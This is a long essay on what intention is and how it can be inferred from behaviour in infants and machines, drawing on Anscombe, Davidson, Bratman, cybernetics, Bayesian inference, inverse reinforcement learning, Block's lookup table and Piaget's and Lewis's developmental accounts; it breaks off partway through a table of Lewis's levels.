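# Intention and its behavioural signs in infants and machines

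## What an intention is, and how it differs from a desire, a goal and a movement

An intention is a state that settles an agent on doing something and guides what the agent then does. Someone who intends to post a letter has stopped weighing whether to post it and will look for a letterbox. Philosophers study intention partly because blame and praise so often depend on it. It also comes up for psychologists who study infants and people who study computers. Both groups observe behaviour that looks purposeful, and neither can ask the infant or computer what it intends and trust the answer.

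A baby sees a toy on the far side of a mat. She leans, stretches out an arm and keeps stretching, though the toy is well out of reach. A computer program has a command ready and will run it when a signal arrives. Does either of them intend anything?

In 2012, a member of the public put a case much like the second one to a panel of philosophers. Antony (2012) pointed out that the questioner had described the computer as "trying" to run its code, and trying already involves intending. Similarly, "stretching for the toy" assumes that the baby has a purpose, while a neutral description would give the angle of the arm and leave out the toy. Antony also thought the delay irrelevant. A person who intends to type the letter x starts almost at once, and a person who intends to write a philosophy paper may not start for a very long time, but both have an intention. So the fact that the program is still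 waiting isn't evidence of whether it has one.

### Desire, goal, movement and intentionality

A desire is a state of wanting something. It may conflict with other desires, and it need not lead to action. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, imagines a man who has a yen all his life to drink a can of paint. He could die without ever having intended to drink any. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), philosophers largely agree that whoever intends to do something also wants to do it, at least in a thin sense. A man who visits a tiresome uncle out of duty has no appetite for the visit, but something moves him to go. The entry quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that the "primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". The baby seems to show that sign, which is fair evidence that she wants something, but not yet that she has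 settled on anything.

A goal is the outcome towards which behaviour is directed, whether or not the system represents that outcome. Behaviour is goal-directed if it tends to reach the same outcome from different starting points and adjusts when something blocks it. *The Priority of Intentional Action*, a paper on how people come to understand action, gives sunflowers and heat-seeking missiles as examples of things that are goal-directed but are not agents. People sometimes say "intention" when they mean only a goal, but the paper sets that sense aside. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a level between the missile and the adult human, purposeful activity that falls short of intentional action, and illustrates it with a spider discussed by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A single look at the baby can't rule out that her behaviour is also at this level.

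A movement is a change in the position of the body, and it can happen without any intention. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) mentions the muscular spasm that people sometimes have as they fall asleep, which can move a leg without the person intending anything.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean that a state is about something. The belief that snow is white has intentionality because it is about snow, but it involves no decision to act. An intention is only one of the states that have intentionality. Antony calls the double use of the word confusing, and it causes particular trouble with computers, because asking whether a computer has intentionality means asking whether its internal states mean anything at all. Those states could conceivably have meaning even if the computer intended nothing.

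### Wittgenstein's subtraction

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein contrasts a movement with an action. He notes that whenever I raise my arm, the arm also goes up, and asks what is "left over" if we subtract the arm's going up from my raising it.

Baker (2005) points out that an arm can rise without its owner raising it, for example if she falls into water and the water pushes it up, or if a strong person lifts it. In the second case somebody intends the arm to rise, but that person isn't its owner. Baker concludes, as most people would, that raising an arm also takes something mental on the owner's part: she wants, decides or intends to raise it.

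Raising an arm takes more than the arm's rising and a feeling of moving it. Wittgenstein describes a person in a laboratory who, under an electric current and with his eyes shut, says he is moving his arm up and down while the arm stays still. Suppose he does have that feeling, and a pulley lifts his arm at that moment. His arm would rise while he felt he was moving it, but he would not have raised it.

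*Remarks on the "Thickness" of Action Description* (2022) argues that Wittgenstein gives the subtraction question to an imagined interlocutor and himself rejects it as a confusion of categories. Some of his nearby remarks fit that reading. He denies that a person who raises an arm voluntarily uses any instrument to do so, and that a wish could be such an instrument. In *Wittgenstein's Subtraction Question*, Audi does look for an answer, but he finds the most obvious answer, that an intention causes the movement, too simple.

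The disagreement affects where to look for intention. If intention is an ingredient added to movement, it is inside the baby or the machine, and behaviour is at best a clue to it. If it isn't, we should study how the movement fits with what comes before and after. Wittgenstein leans towards the second view, and gives a cat stalking a bird as an example of the natural expression of an intention.

### Anscombe and the question "Why?"

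Philosophers speak of intention in three cases: a person intends to do something later, does one thing with the intention of bringing about another, or does something intentionally. A theory of intention has to explain what these have in common. Anscombe starts with what people are doing now. In a passage quoted in O'Brien's *Actions and questions*, she defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies, the sense in which a positive answer "gives a reason for acting". "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a "Why?" with a cause that isn't a reason for acting. The question doesn't apply if the agent says "I did not know I was doing that", but it still applies if she says "for no particular reason".

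The same behaviour can be intentional under one description and not under another. In Anscombe's example, a man working a pump handle is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, refilling a house's water supply and, because the water is poisoned, poisoning the people who live there. If someone asks him why he is moving his arm, and keeps asking why, he gives the later descriptions in order. His last answer gives the intention with which he does all the rest. Anscombe denies that calling an action intentional means mentioning an extra feature that accompanied it.

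She also holds that agents know what they are doing without having to observe it. She illustrates this with a shopper who has a list and a detective who follows him, writing down what he buys. An intention is like the shopper's list. Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that if list and basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket.

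A baby can't answer the question "Why?", so Anscombe's account would exclude every infant if it required a spoken reply. I doubt this is the best reading, since she discusses intention in animals in the same section where she says that "intentional" relates to a form of description of events, and an observer can apply a description to a creature that will never speak. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more demanding view, inspired by Anscombe, on which acting for a reason requires the agent to know what she is doing and why. This requirement distinguishes acting for a reason from the merely purposive behaviour of other animals. On this view, one would have to show that the baby knows, without watching her arm, that she is reaching for the toy.

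A machine's stated reasons are weak evidence of intention, because a programmer can make a program print a reason for anything it does. Wittgenstein observed that even the most explicit expression of an intention isn't enough evidence of one. Anscombe sets a stricter condition. Someone who does one thing in order to bring about another must treat "but if you do that, it won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. A program fails this condition if it prints a reason but carries on unchanged when that reason no longer holds. The waiting program's command does resemble the shopper's list, because if command and output differ, the output is wrong. But it is wrong by the programmer's standard, and nothing so far suggests that the program has a standard of its own.

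### Davidson and the right kind of cause

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that reasons alone don't explain an action, because a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. The reason she acts for is the one that causes her action. Such a reason consists of a belief and what Davidson called a pro attitude, a broad term that covers desires, urges, moral views and passing fancies. For example, a cook adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve the taste and believes that sage will do it. The want and the belief make the action reasonable from his point of view, and they also cause it.

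This runs into the problem of deviant causal chains, where the right states cause the right movement in the wrong way. Davidson's example is a climber holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement they would justify, yet he didn't let go intentionally. Davidson could say only that the states must cause the action "in the right way", and he despaired of spelling out that way.

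A case like the climber's can arise with a baby. Suppose she wants a toy, and the sight of it excites her so much that her arms fly forward. An onlooker sees an arm going towards the toy, and the baby does want it, but she hasn't reached for it. Some philosophers hope to exclude such cases by requiring that the mental state continue to guide the movement. On that view, a correction in mid-reach would be better evidence of intention than a single lunge, though not conclusive, because missiles also correct their course.

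In 1963 Davidson denied that "the intention with which" someone acts refers to any state of the person. But a man may intend to build a squirrel house and never start work on it, so his intention can't be just a way of redescribing something he does. By 1978 Davidson accepted that intending is a state in its own right, and took it to be an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable.

Davidson also argued that a person can intend to do something without believing that she will succeed. A man who presses hard on his paper to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is legible, but if it is, he made it intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a case closer to infancy, in which a patient recovering from paralysis tries to clench a numbed fist behind his back and can't tell whether it is closing. Others reply that such people intend only to try. Davidson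 does hold that nobody can intend what she believes to be impossible. So the baby's failure to get the toy doesn't show that she lacked the intention, unless she believed she couldn't get it, and it would take some argument to show that she had such a belief.

What Davidson does require is belief and desire. *The Priority of Intentional Action* quotes him in 1999 as holding that intentional action can't emerge before them. Antony starts from much the same requirement and applies it to computers. She takes beliefs and desires to be states defined by what they do in a system that handles representations, and sees no reason in principle why a computer couldn't have them. Her objection is to the representations in the computers of 2012, which in her view meant only what designers and users chose to read into them. (Daniel Dennett, as she notes, would ask only whether it is fruitful to describe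 the machine as believing and intending.)

### Bratman and commitment

Michael Bratman's planning theory (1987) starts with intentions about future action and treats them as elements of partial plans. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to visit her sister on Friday. She has settled that she will go but not how, so she needs to choose a means, such as train or car. Her intention also rules out accepting a dinner invitation for Friday, since she can't do both. And on Wednesday, if nothing important has changed, she doesn't reconsider whether to go. A desire, even her strongest at the moment, need not have any of these effects. She may want a cake more than anything else in the shop and still be undecided about buying one.

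Bratman allows that some purposeful behaviour doesn't fit this pattern. In one example, two cups slide off a table, and a man grabs at both, knowing that he can save only one. If he saves the left one, he has saved it intentionally. But he can't consistently have intended to save each cup, because he knew that he couldn't save both. Bratman proposes that the man intended to try for each cup, while a "guiding desire" directed each hand. The philosopher Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies states that look like intentions. The extra state may be what we need to describe infants, since a baby could have a desire that steers her arm without having a plan. It is less clear whether that desire counts as an intention, because it guides her movement without settling what she will do.

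Bratman's conditions don't mention speech, but they require a creature to hold an aim over time, look for means and drop options that clash with the aim. It is hard to see what a baby on a mat could do to show an aim for tomorrow. Wittgenstein remarked that we say a dog is afraid his master will beat him, but not that he is afraid his master will beat him tomorrow. For a machine, the same conditions read almost like a specification, and computer scientists have written programs to meet them. The waiting program doesn't meet them, because although its command persists until the signal comes, it doesn't have to look for means or rule out any options.

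### Prior intention and intention in action

John Searle distinguished prior intentions, which an agent forms before acting, from intentions in action, which are intentions to be doing something now. People often have the second without the first, as when someone waves to a friend without having planned to. In the opening cases, the baby might have only intentions in action, intending to reach while reaching but never beforehand. The program, if it has anything like an intention, has a prior one and has not yet acted on it.

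Whether an infant can have intentions before she can plan depends on whether intention in action can exist without prior intention. *The Priority of Intentional Action* describes a standard view on which prior intention comes first, and acting with an intention means being in a plan-like state while carrying it out. On that view, an infant who can't plan has neither kind. If the view is wrong and intention in action can exist alone, she may have it months before she makes a plan. Intention in action is also harder to study because, as the same paper notes, it is difficult to separate from the action. Failed actions may help, since when an infant keeps adjusting her reach towards a toy she never touches, we can at least distinguish her aim from success.

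Three questions follow. The first is what behaviour can show about intention, since a spider's movements, a missile's course and an excited flail can all look intentional without being so. The second is whether infants intend to do things before they can succeed at them. Much of the research on infants concerns when they recognise *other* people's intentions, which is a separate matter. The third is whether a computer could itself intend something, or whether the purpose would always belong to whoever wrote or used the program.

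## How behaviour is read as a sign of intention, and how the sign can mislead

People usually find out what others intend by watching them. A woman comes to a locked door, tries the handle, rummages in her bag, walks round to the back of the house and climbs in through a window. Anyone watching can tell that she is trying to get inside, though they may not know whose house it is.

### The usual signs

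| Sign | What an observer might see | What observers take it to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | She carries on after the handle fails | She is after an outcome, and turning the handle was only a way to get it |
| Different means to one end | She tries the handle, then her keys, then the window | One goal explains several unlike movements |
| Correction after error | She takes out the wrong key and puts it back | She compares what she is doing with what she wants |
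| Stopping on success | Once inside, she leaves the doors and windows alone | Being inside was the goal |
| Reaction to failure | She swears at the lock, or gives up and phones a friend | She wanted or expected something that didn't happen |

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls persistence and plasticity the "two traditional behavioral signs" of goal-directed systems. The philosopher Ernest Nagel defined plasticity as reaching the same outcome by different routes, and persistence as adjusting to obstacles, including by correcting course.

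Stopping matters most for working out which goal someone has. If the woman climbed out again and went back in through the same window, we would start to think she was there to climb. The psychologist Edward Tolman and the philosopher Stephen Pepper included a stopping point in their account of purpose, which *Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* (1980) examines. On their account, someone acts with a purpose if she "persists until" she achieves it, varying her responses until one works, and if she is "docile" with respect to it, by which Tolman meant roughly that she can learn.

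All five are signs of goal-directed behaviour, but behaviour can be goal-directed without an intention. A recurring desire could produce much the same persistence in someone who never decided what to do.

### Infants as observers

Infants seem to read some of these signs before they can talk. In an experiment Amanda Woodward published in 1998, infants aged about six and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. Woodward then switched the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for the other toy than when it reached to a new place for the same toy. Infants tend to look longer at what strikes them as new, so they had apparently noticed which toy the person was reaching for. They did not show this pattern when a rod, rather than a hand, touched the toy.

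In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed twelve-month-olds an animation of a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a large circle. When the experimenters removed the barrier, the infants looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across, although they had already seen the jump many times. The researchers concluded that infants expect an agent to take the most efficient route available, but the circles in this experiment were only drawings and had no goals of their own.

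According to *Infants' Grasp of Others' Intentions*, infants' own ability to act correlates with their tendency to see other people's actions as organised by goals. Helping infants to perform a new action also changes how they see that action in others. These findings may be indirect evidence that the infants' own actions have goals, but they don't show that infants intend anything.

### Purpose defined by feedback

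Purpose may simply be a pattern in behaviour, with nothing behind it to find. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow came close to saying this in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces their paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" studies objects by their inputs and outputs, without examining what is inside them. Behaviour counts as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. The paper acknowledges that this definition is vague, but it still excludes some machines. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock has a purpose for its owner,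 but its hands don't move towards any final condition. A target-seeking torpedo does move towards one, and Rosenblueth and colleagues call it intrinsically purposeful.

Negative feedback guides the torpedo, which detects the gap between where it is heading and where the target is, and steers to reduce it. A snake striking at a frog moves too fast for any signal from the frog to alter the strike once it has begun, so the paper puts the strike in a separate class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. The paper also claims that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time, which the snake presumably gets before it strikes. Some feedback is also predictive. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

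The signs can also mislead by making an intention hard to see. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient is asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets near, and he spills the water. They compare him to a machine with badly damped feedback, which overshoots, over-corrects and misses. He surely intended to drink. A young infant's flailing could hide an intention in the same way.

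The paper takes its concept of purpose from voluntary action. It argues that when someone decides to drink, she selects a purpose and her muscles carry it out, and it calls this purpose "a physiological fact". But the paper's method ignores what happens inside an object, so it can't detect such a fact. It shows only that the torpedo's outward behaviour follows the same pattern as hers.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that a motionless object would then be behaving whenever things moved around it. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo's run ends with contact, an explosion, a hole in a ship and scraps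 of metal on the seabed. We call the contact or the explosion its goal because we know what torpedoes are for.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener answered Taylor's objections to the first paper by arguing that a machine's goal can differ from its designer's. A badly made weapon might reliably pursue the wrong targets, and an experimenter could discover this by moving objects around and watching how the weapon responded. This example supports their claim, but it is less help in explaining a search for something that doesn't exist. A man searching an attic for a will that nobody ever wrote has a goal but gets no signal from it. Some representation of the will must be guiding him, so explaining his search requires referring to something inside him.

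### Marbles, vehicles and Builder

A marble in a bowl shows both of the traditional signs of having a goal. It reaches the bottom from any side, and it still gets there if something knocks it off course. A pendulum in a gusty room shows them too. Bedau contrasts these with the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90 per cent water, in which the kidneys take water out and the muscles release it. Most people would agree that the blood system has a goal and the marble doesn't, but the difference is hard to state.

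Nagel tried to exclude the marble from goal-directed systems by requiring that several independent variables govern the system. Bedau replies that a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches as the temperature changes has two such variables and no goal. If we instead require two independent forces that return the system to its original state, a steel pendulum above a magnet still qualifies. Requiring the forces to be coordinated would exclude that pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the water in the blood. Nagel later required that the system's own structure bring about the balance, but the marble also depends on structure, since it stops returning to the bottom if the bowl breaks.

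Bedau thinks these repairs fail because they try to do without any notion of value. If he is right, watching a system for longer would never settle whether it has a goal. Others would accept that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that a marble has it to a very small degree. Rosenblueth and Wiener apparently counted a magnetic compass as goal-directed. Nagel objected that almost every process would then count, and the word would no longer distinguish anything.

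In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg describes imaginary carts with two light sensors at the front and two driven wheels. If each sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side, a lamp on the left makes the left wheel turn faster and the cart swerves away. If each sensor speeds up the opposite wheel instead, the cart turns towards the lamp and drives into it at speed. Onlookers would call the first cart timid and the second aggressive. In a third design, each sensor slows the wheel on its own side, and the cart turns towards the lamp and stops facing it. With only two wires, this cart can reach the lamp from different starting points, correct its course and stop when it arrives. Braitenberg thought that inventing such a device was much easier than working out its mechanism from outside, and that people who try to work it out tend to guess something too complicated.

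In *Intentions*, a page of *The Society of Mind*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky compares a ball rolling downhill with Builder, a simple mechanism that stacks blocks. The ball seems to try to get round obstacles. Builder takes back blocks we remove and rebuilds its tower if we knock it down, but it only finds blocks and puts them on top of other blocks. Minsky concludes that persistence isn't enough for a goal, and that a system also needs some image or description of a desired state. He uses the term "difference-engine" for a mechanism that has such a description and keeps working until the description is met.

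Minsky declines to say whether difference-engines "really" want anything, pointing out that the physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert could predict a rolling ball's path by treating it as a difference-engine that reduces its own energy. He seems to dismiss the question too quickly. If a machine contains a description of a tower, an engineer can find it, change it into a description of a wall, and see whether the machine starts building walls. The ball contains no description to change. Minsky's second requirement therefore marks a real difference between the machine and the ball, but someone has to look inside the machine to find it.

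### Weighing the evidence

Watching still counts for something, and Bayes' rule says how much. The rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 1.

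Suppose a toy robot sets off across a floor that has a red box and a blue box on it. Its goal may be to reach the red box or the blue box, or it may be running a fixed script, a recorded series of moves that takes no account of the boxes. It rolls towards the red box, and when someone puts an obstacle in its way, it goes round.

| | Goal A | Goal B | Fixed script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
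| Likelihood of the path | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability after the path | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Likelihood of the detour | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Probability after the detour | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

For the path, multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.32, 0.08 and 0.16, which add up to 0.56, and dividing each by 0.56 gives the third row. The path counts heavily against goal B. It doesn't distinguish goal A from the script, because it was equally likely under both, so goal A remains twice as probable as the script. The detour does distinguish them, because a recorded series of moves would go round a new obstacle only by luck.

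Now suppose that half of the script's prior belongs to a more elaborate script with a rule for going round obstacles. This elaborate script predicts the path and the detour exactly as well as goal A does. The final probabilities are then about 0.77 for goal A, 0.19 for the script with the detour rule, 0.03 for goal B and 0.01 for the plain script. Goal A is still four times as probable as the script with the detour rule, and repeating the same test wouldn't change that ratio because both predict the same behaviour equally well.

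A different test might distinguish intention from a fixed rule, since the rule may not cover moving the red box or reaching a dead end. A sceptic can add a rule for each case, but a script written to fit every result after the fact is improbable from the start. This argument is weaker for machines, because the builder may have known which tests were coming and written the rules in advance. Simulated babies that behave like real ones in an experiment raise the same difficulty.

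The likelihoods also depend on what we think the agent can do. If a baby who wants a toy flails in almost the same way as one who doesn't, the two likelihoods are nearly equal, and watching the baby tells us little about whether it wants the toy. The 0.93 is also only the probability of a goal. Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* describes a standard distinction between response behaviour, which associations can explain, and genuinely purposive action, which must be explained by reasons. If the robot headed for the red box because of a learnt association, it would have a goal in this report's sense without acting for a reason.

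### Many rewards fit one behaviour

Computer scientists meet the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state an agent can be in, and looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it the best possible. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with showing that the behaviour may not settle the answer, because infinitely many reward functions may fit it in a single environment.

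If an agent gets the same reward everywhere, all its actions are equally good. A constant reward therefore fits any behaviour, and no number of experiments can rule it out. A Bayesian can still call it improbable, because an indifferent agent might have done anything and so was unlikely to take the particular path observed.

Another reason is only a matter of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The agent compares the total future reward it expects from each action. Adding the same number to every state's reward shifts these totals equally, and multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change which total is largest. Amin and Singh say that such reward functions aren't really different, and there seems to be nothing more to learn by telling them apart.

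The ambiguity that matters for reading goals arises when an experiment doesn't separate two real alternatives. Suppose a mouse always turns left in a maze that has both food and its nest on the left. It may value either the food or the nest. If the experimenter moves the nest to the right, the next run will tell us more about which. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will needs only a small number of well-chosen experiments to remove this kind of ambiguity completely. One environment generally isn't enough. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that when a person and a machine have only a single task, the problem remains even if they act together and the person can help clear up the machine's uncertainty.

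This helps experimenters, but the proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally for some reward function, and babies don't. It also assumes that the script with the detour rule has a goal, which is the very thing in question. The method would even find a reward function for the marble, because the marble behaves just as it would if low places were rewarding.

### Dennett's stance and Block's table

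Daniel Dennett would say that once the pattern of behaviour is rich enough, there is no further fact to look for. Antony explains Dennett's view with a game of chess or hearts against a computer. A player can predict the computer's moves by supposing that it knows the rules and the state of play, wants to win, and acts rationally. Dennett calls this taking the "intentional stance". He holds that if the predictions keep working, the player is no longer pretending, and the computer does believe, want and intend. He even takes this stance towards natural selection.

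Dennett's view doesn't have to attribute intentions to the marble. He admits that one could say a lectern wants to stay where it is, but this predicts nothing we didn't already know. The robot with the detour rule is a harder case. For Dennett, its status would depend on how far the pattern in its behaviour extends. If it also copes with dead ends and moved boxes, calling its behaviour a "script" starts to look like a prejudice about how it works.

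Ned Block's 1981 machine is designed to show the whole pattern of behaviour without a suitable internal process, and Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) describes how it works. The machine stores every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one of the speakers comes across as an ordinary person. When someone types a sentence, it finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this after each new sentence, matching everything said so far, until the hour is up.

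Block was writing about intelligence, but his case also applies to intention. At least in conversation, the machine could meet Bratman's conditions as well as the woman who plans to visit her sister on Friday does. Block thought a similar machine could control a whole body, and Dennett's view would make it hard to deny that this second machine has intentions. Block held a view he called psychologism, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. If intention works the same way, Block's machine is a counterexample to any purely behavioural test for intention.

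The obvious objection to Block's lookup table is that nobody could build it. McDermott limits the judge to 500 characters per turn, mostly common words, and still gets about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for one turn. The observable universe contains only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ of the smallest volumes that physicists discuss. For some fifty exchanges, he estimates that the table would need about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. (His figure for one turn implies even more, but either table would be too large to build.) Block answered that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere. That possibility is enough for an argument about what intelligence *is*, since a definition has to hold for strange cases too, but it doesn't show that behaviour is poor evidence in a universe like ours.

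McDermott also denies that the table is obviously mindless. He sets aside the version in which people wrote all the entries by imagining the conversations, because that table would only record their mental states. He starts instead with a program that models a human mind. Programmers routinely use automatic rules to turn one program into another that gives the same outputs faster, often by working out results in advance. Enough of this optimisation could in principle turn the model into the table. He argues that anyone who would grant mental states to the original should therefore grant them to the optimised version, so no one can dismiss the table without argument.

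He is right that the table seems more trivial than it is, because we picture the small lookup program and forget the table. But optimising a program can preserve its answers while losing the states that led to them, and intention is a state. A person's intention to visit her sister is one state that affects many different conversations. The table has separate entries for each conversation, and changing any single entry would not change the plan in all of them. On the definition used here, that is a reason to doubt that the table intends the visit, even if the program it came from did.

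The argument from the table's size also applies to the robot. Someone can write a script with one detour rule or fifty, but a script with a separate entry for every situation soon becomes too large to exist. If a baby or a machine deals sensibly with enough situations that nobody prepared it for, lookup can't be the explanation, and something more compact must be producing the behaviour. That could be an intention or a feedback loop like the torpedo's.

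## The argument that infants want and intend before they can act on it

An observer can infer a goal only from behaviour that has some order. The movements of a three-week-old baby lying beside a rattle have very little. Her arms wave about and a hand occasionally brushes the rattle, but nobody watching could tell whether she wants it. She may have no aim, or she may want the rattle but be unable to direct her arm to it.

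People who think that infants have aims before they have the ability to achieve them may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that infants want things before they can get them. A baby who waves her arms at a rattle may want it without trying to get it. A stronger claim is that infants intend an end before they have the skill to bring it about, in which case her waving would be a very bad attempt at a grasp. The strongest is that infants have intentions that no behaviour yet shows, so she could intend to get the rattle while her arms lay still. A baby who only wants the rattle may look just like one who is trying to grab it, so evidence of wanting can easily be mistaken for evidence of trying.

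### Bruner's account of early skill

In *Organization of Early Skilled Action* (1973), the psychologist Jerome Bruner argued that infants form intentions before they have the skill to carry them out. On his account, a skill starts when something arouses an intention. The intention specifies an end state, such as having a rattle in the hand, but includes very few directions for reaching it. It triggers acts the baby can already perform, perhaps thrusting out an arm and opening a hand, which she combines clumsily. Feedback then improves the combination until it takes less of her attention. This frees her to analyse the task further and build longer actions from the sequences she has mastered.

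This account is attractive because practice seems to need a standard. A swipe that misses the rattle by a centimetre is a smaller error than one that misses by ten only if the baby is trying to hold the rattle. So it seems she must have that goal before she can improve at all.

Trial and error could also explain how a baby learns to reach for a rattle. Suppose her arm waves at random, touching things feels good, and her brain makes whatever movement came just before a touch more likely. Over some weeks her hand would go to the rattle more and more often, even though she never set out to hold it. If Bruner is right, her earliest attempts should show some direction before she has ever succeeded, whereas if she learns purely by trial and error, direction should appear only after some lucky contacts.

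### Piaget's sequence

Jean Piaget, whose work on infancy Bruner's generation grew up with, put intention much later. *The Development of Intentionality and the Role of Consciousness* (Lewis, 1990) summarises his sequence. A baby starts with innate action patterns. Some of them accidentally produce an effect that prompts her to repeat the action. For example, a kick shakes the cot, and the shaking sets off another kick. Piaget called this loop a circular reaction and regarded it as a habit, because the baby doesn't yet separate her action from its effect and so can't choose the action for the sake of the effect. A three-day-old can learn within minutes to suck at the rate that makes an apparatus deliver a sweet liquid. Piaget would regard that as a habit too, imposed by the apparatus.

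Towards the end of the first year, infants begin to separate means from ends and "set out to obtain a certain result". In the standard example, a child sees a toy out of reach on a rug and pulls the rug. She could already pull and grasp, but now she pulls in order to grasp. Piaget considers even this a limited sort of intention. On Lewis's reading, Piaget assumes full intention, with many means available for many ends, only from about fifteen months.

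Later researchers studied whether infants who pull the rug are trying to get the toy. *The kinematics of intent* (Claxton, 2002) describes how Peter Willatts gave infants a cloth, sometimes with a toy on it. Six-month-olds behaved much the same either way, so they were probably interested in the cloth. When there was a toy, seven- and eight-month-olds pulled the cloth without playing with it, kept their eyes on the toy and quickly picked it up.

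In another test, Douglas Frye let infants retrieve a toy three times by pulling a cloth, then used a hidden pulley to make the toy move away as they pulled. He reasoned that only an infant who expected the pull to bring the toy would be surprised. Infants aged 8, 16 and 24 months were all surprised. But Frye also tried a string that brought the toy closer when pushed, and this surprised only the older infants. He concluded that there was partial evidence of intention at eight months. Claxton points out that eight-month-olds may simply be worse at showing surprise.

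These results fit Piaget's order, with the change under way by seven or eight months. But they are about using one object to get another. A younger baby who can't do this could still intend to grasp an object in front of her.

### Lewis's argument against Piaget

Michael Lewis objects that Piaget's account mixes two incompatible pictures of human beings. In one, biological and social forces cause whatever people do, and intention explains nothing at any age. In the other, people act from plans and desires, and intention is part of having a mind, so its origin needs no explanation. Piaget applies the first picture to a young baby and the second to the same child a year later, so he has to explain how she got from one to the other.

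Lewis then asks what in the child's behaviour could justify the switch. Infants younger than about eight months stop reaching for an object when it goes out of sight, while older infants keep reaching. One explanation is that early reaching is a routine tied to seeing, and that a better memory later keeps the routine going. Another is that the baby wanted the object all along but, when younger, forgot about it once it was out of sight. Both explanations predict the same reaches. If the early reach is not intentional, it is also hard to say why the later one is, since only memory has changed.

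The usual signs of intention don't help much here either. Piaget took using several means to one end as a sign of intention, but Lewis replies that someone could build a machine, or train a child, to try one response after another until something worked. Nor does always using the same means show a lack of intention. Lewis may, for example, put his left shoe on first every morning because he prefers to.

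Lewis next borrows a puzzle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 1975 against Piaget's theory of how children acquire concepts. Suppose a child is learning the made-up word "blick". She guesses that it means "red and square" and checks this against the things people call blicks. But she can make that guess only if she can already think of something as red and square. If all learning works by testing hypotheses, nobody can learn a concept without already having it, or at least having the simpler concepts that make it up. Lewis argues that intention raises the same problem. An infant who has no intentions would have to discover them, and it is unclear how she could discover something she doesn't already have. She couldn't pick up the idea from adults' talk either, because for Piaget intention belongs to the logical structure of her own thinking.

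This use of the puzzle is weak because Fodor was writing about concepts, and a baby doesn't need the concept of an intention to have one, just as she can digest milk without the concept of digestion. If growth and practice produce a state that settles her on getting the rattle, she has an intention without having had to guess anything. The puzzle would apply later, when she begins to think of herself and other people *as* intending things. It might also apply to what she intends, since a baby who intends to hold a rattle has to represent holding it somehow. But she has already held fingers and blankets, and may represent holding the rattle by remembering what that was like.

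Lewis's point about similar behaviour is stronger, but he also supplies a reply to it. Some studies have found that newborns stick out their tongues when an adult does. Lewis warns against assuming that this comes from the same process as an older child's imitation, even if both count as imitation. Piaget could likewise argue that an early reach and a late reach look alike but come from different processes. He would then need independent evidence of the difference, which the tests with cloths and strings are meant to provide.

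### Lewis's five levels

Lewis holds that every goal-directed system has intention, so he does not have to say when it starts. On his view, only the level of intention develops.

| Level | What it involves | Lewis's example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Necessity | Built-in action that serves survival, with only a general pull towards or away from things | A newborn sucks an object that touches her mouth |
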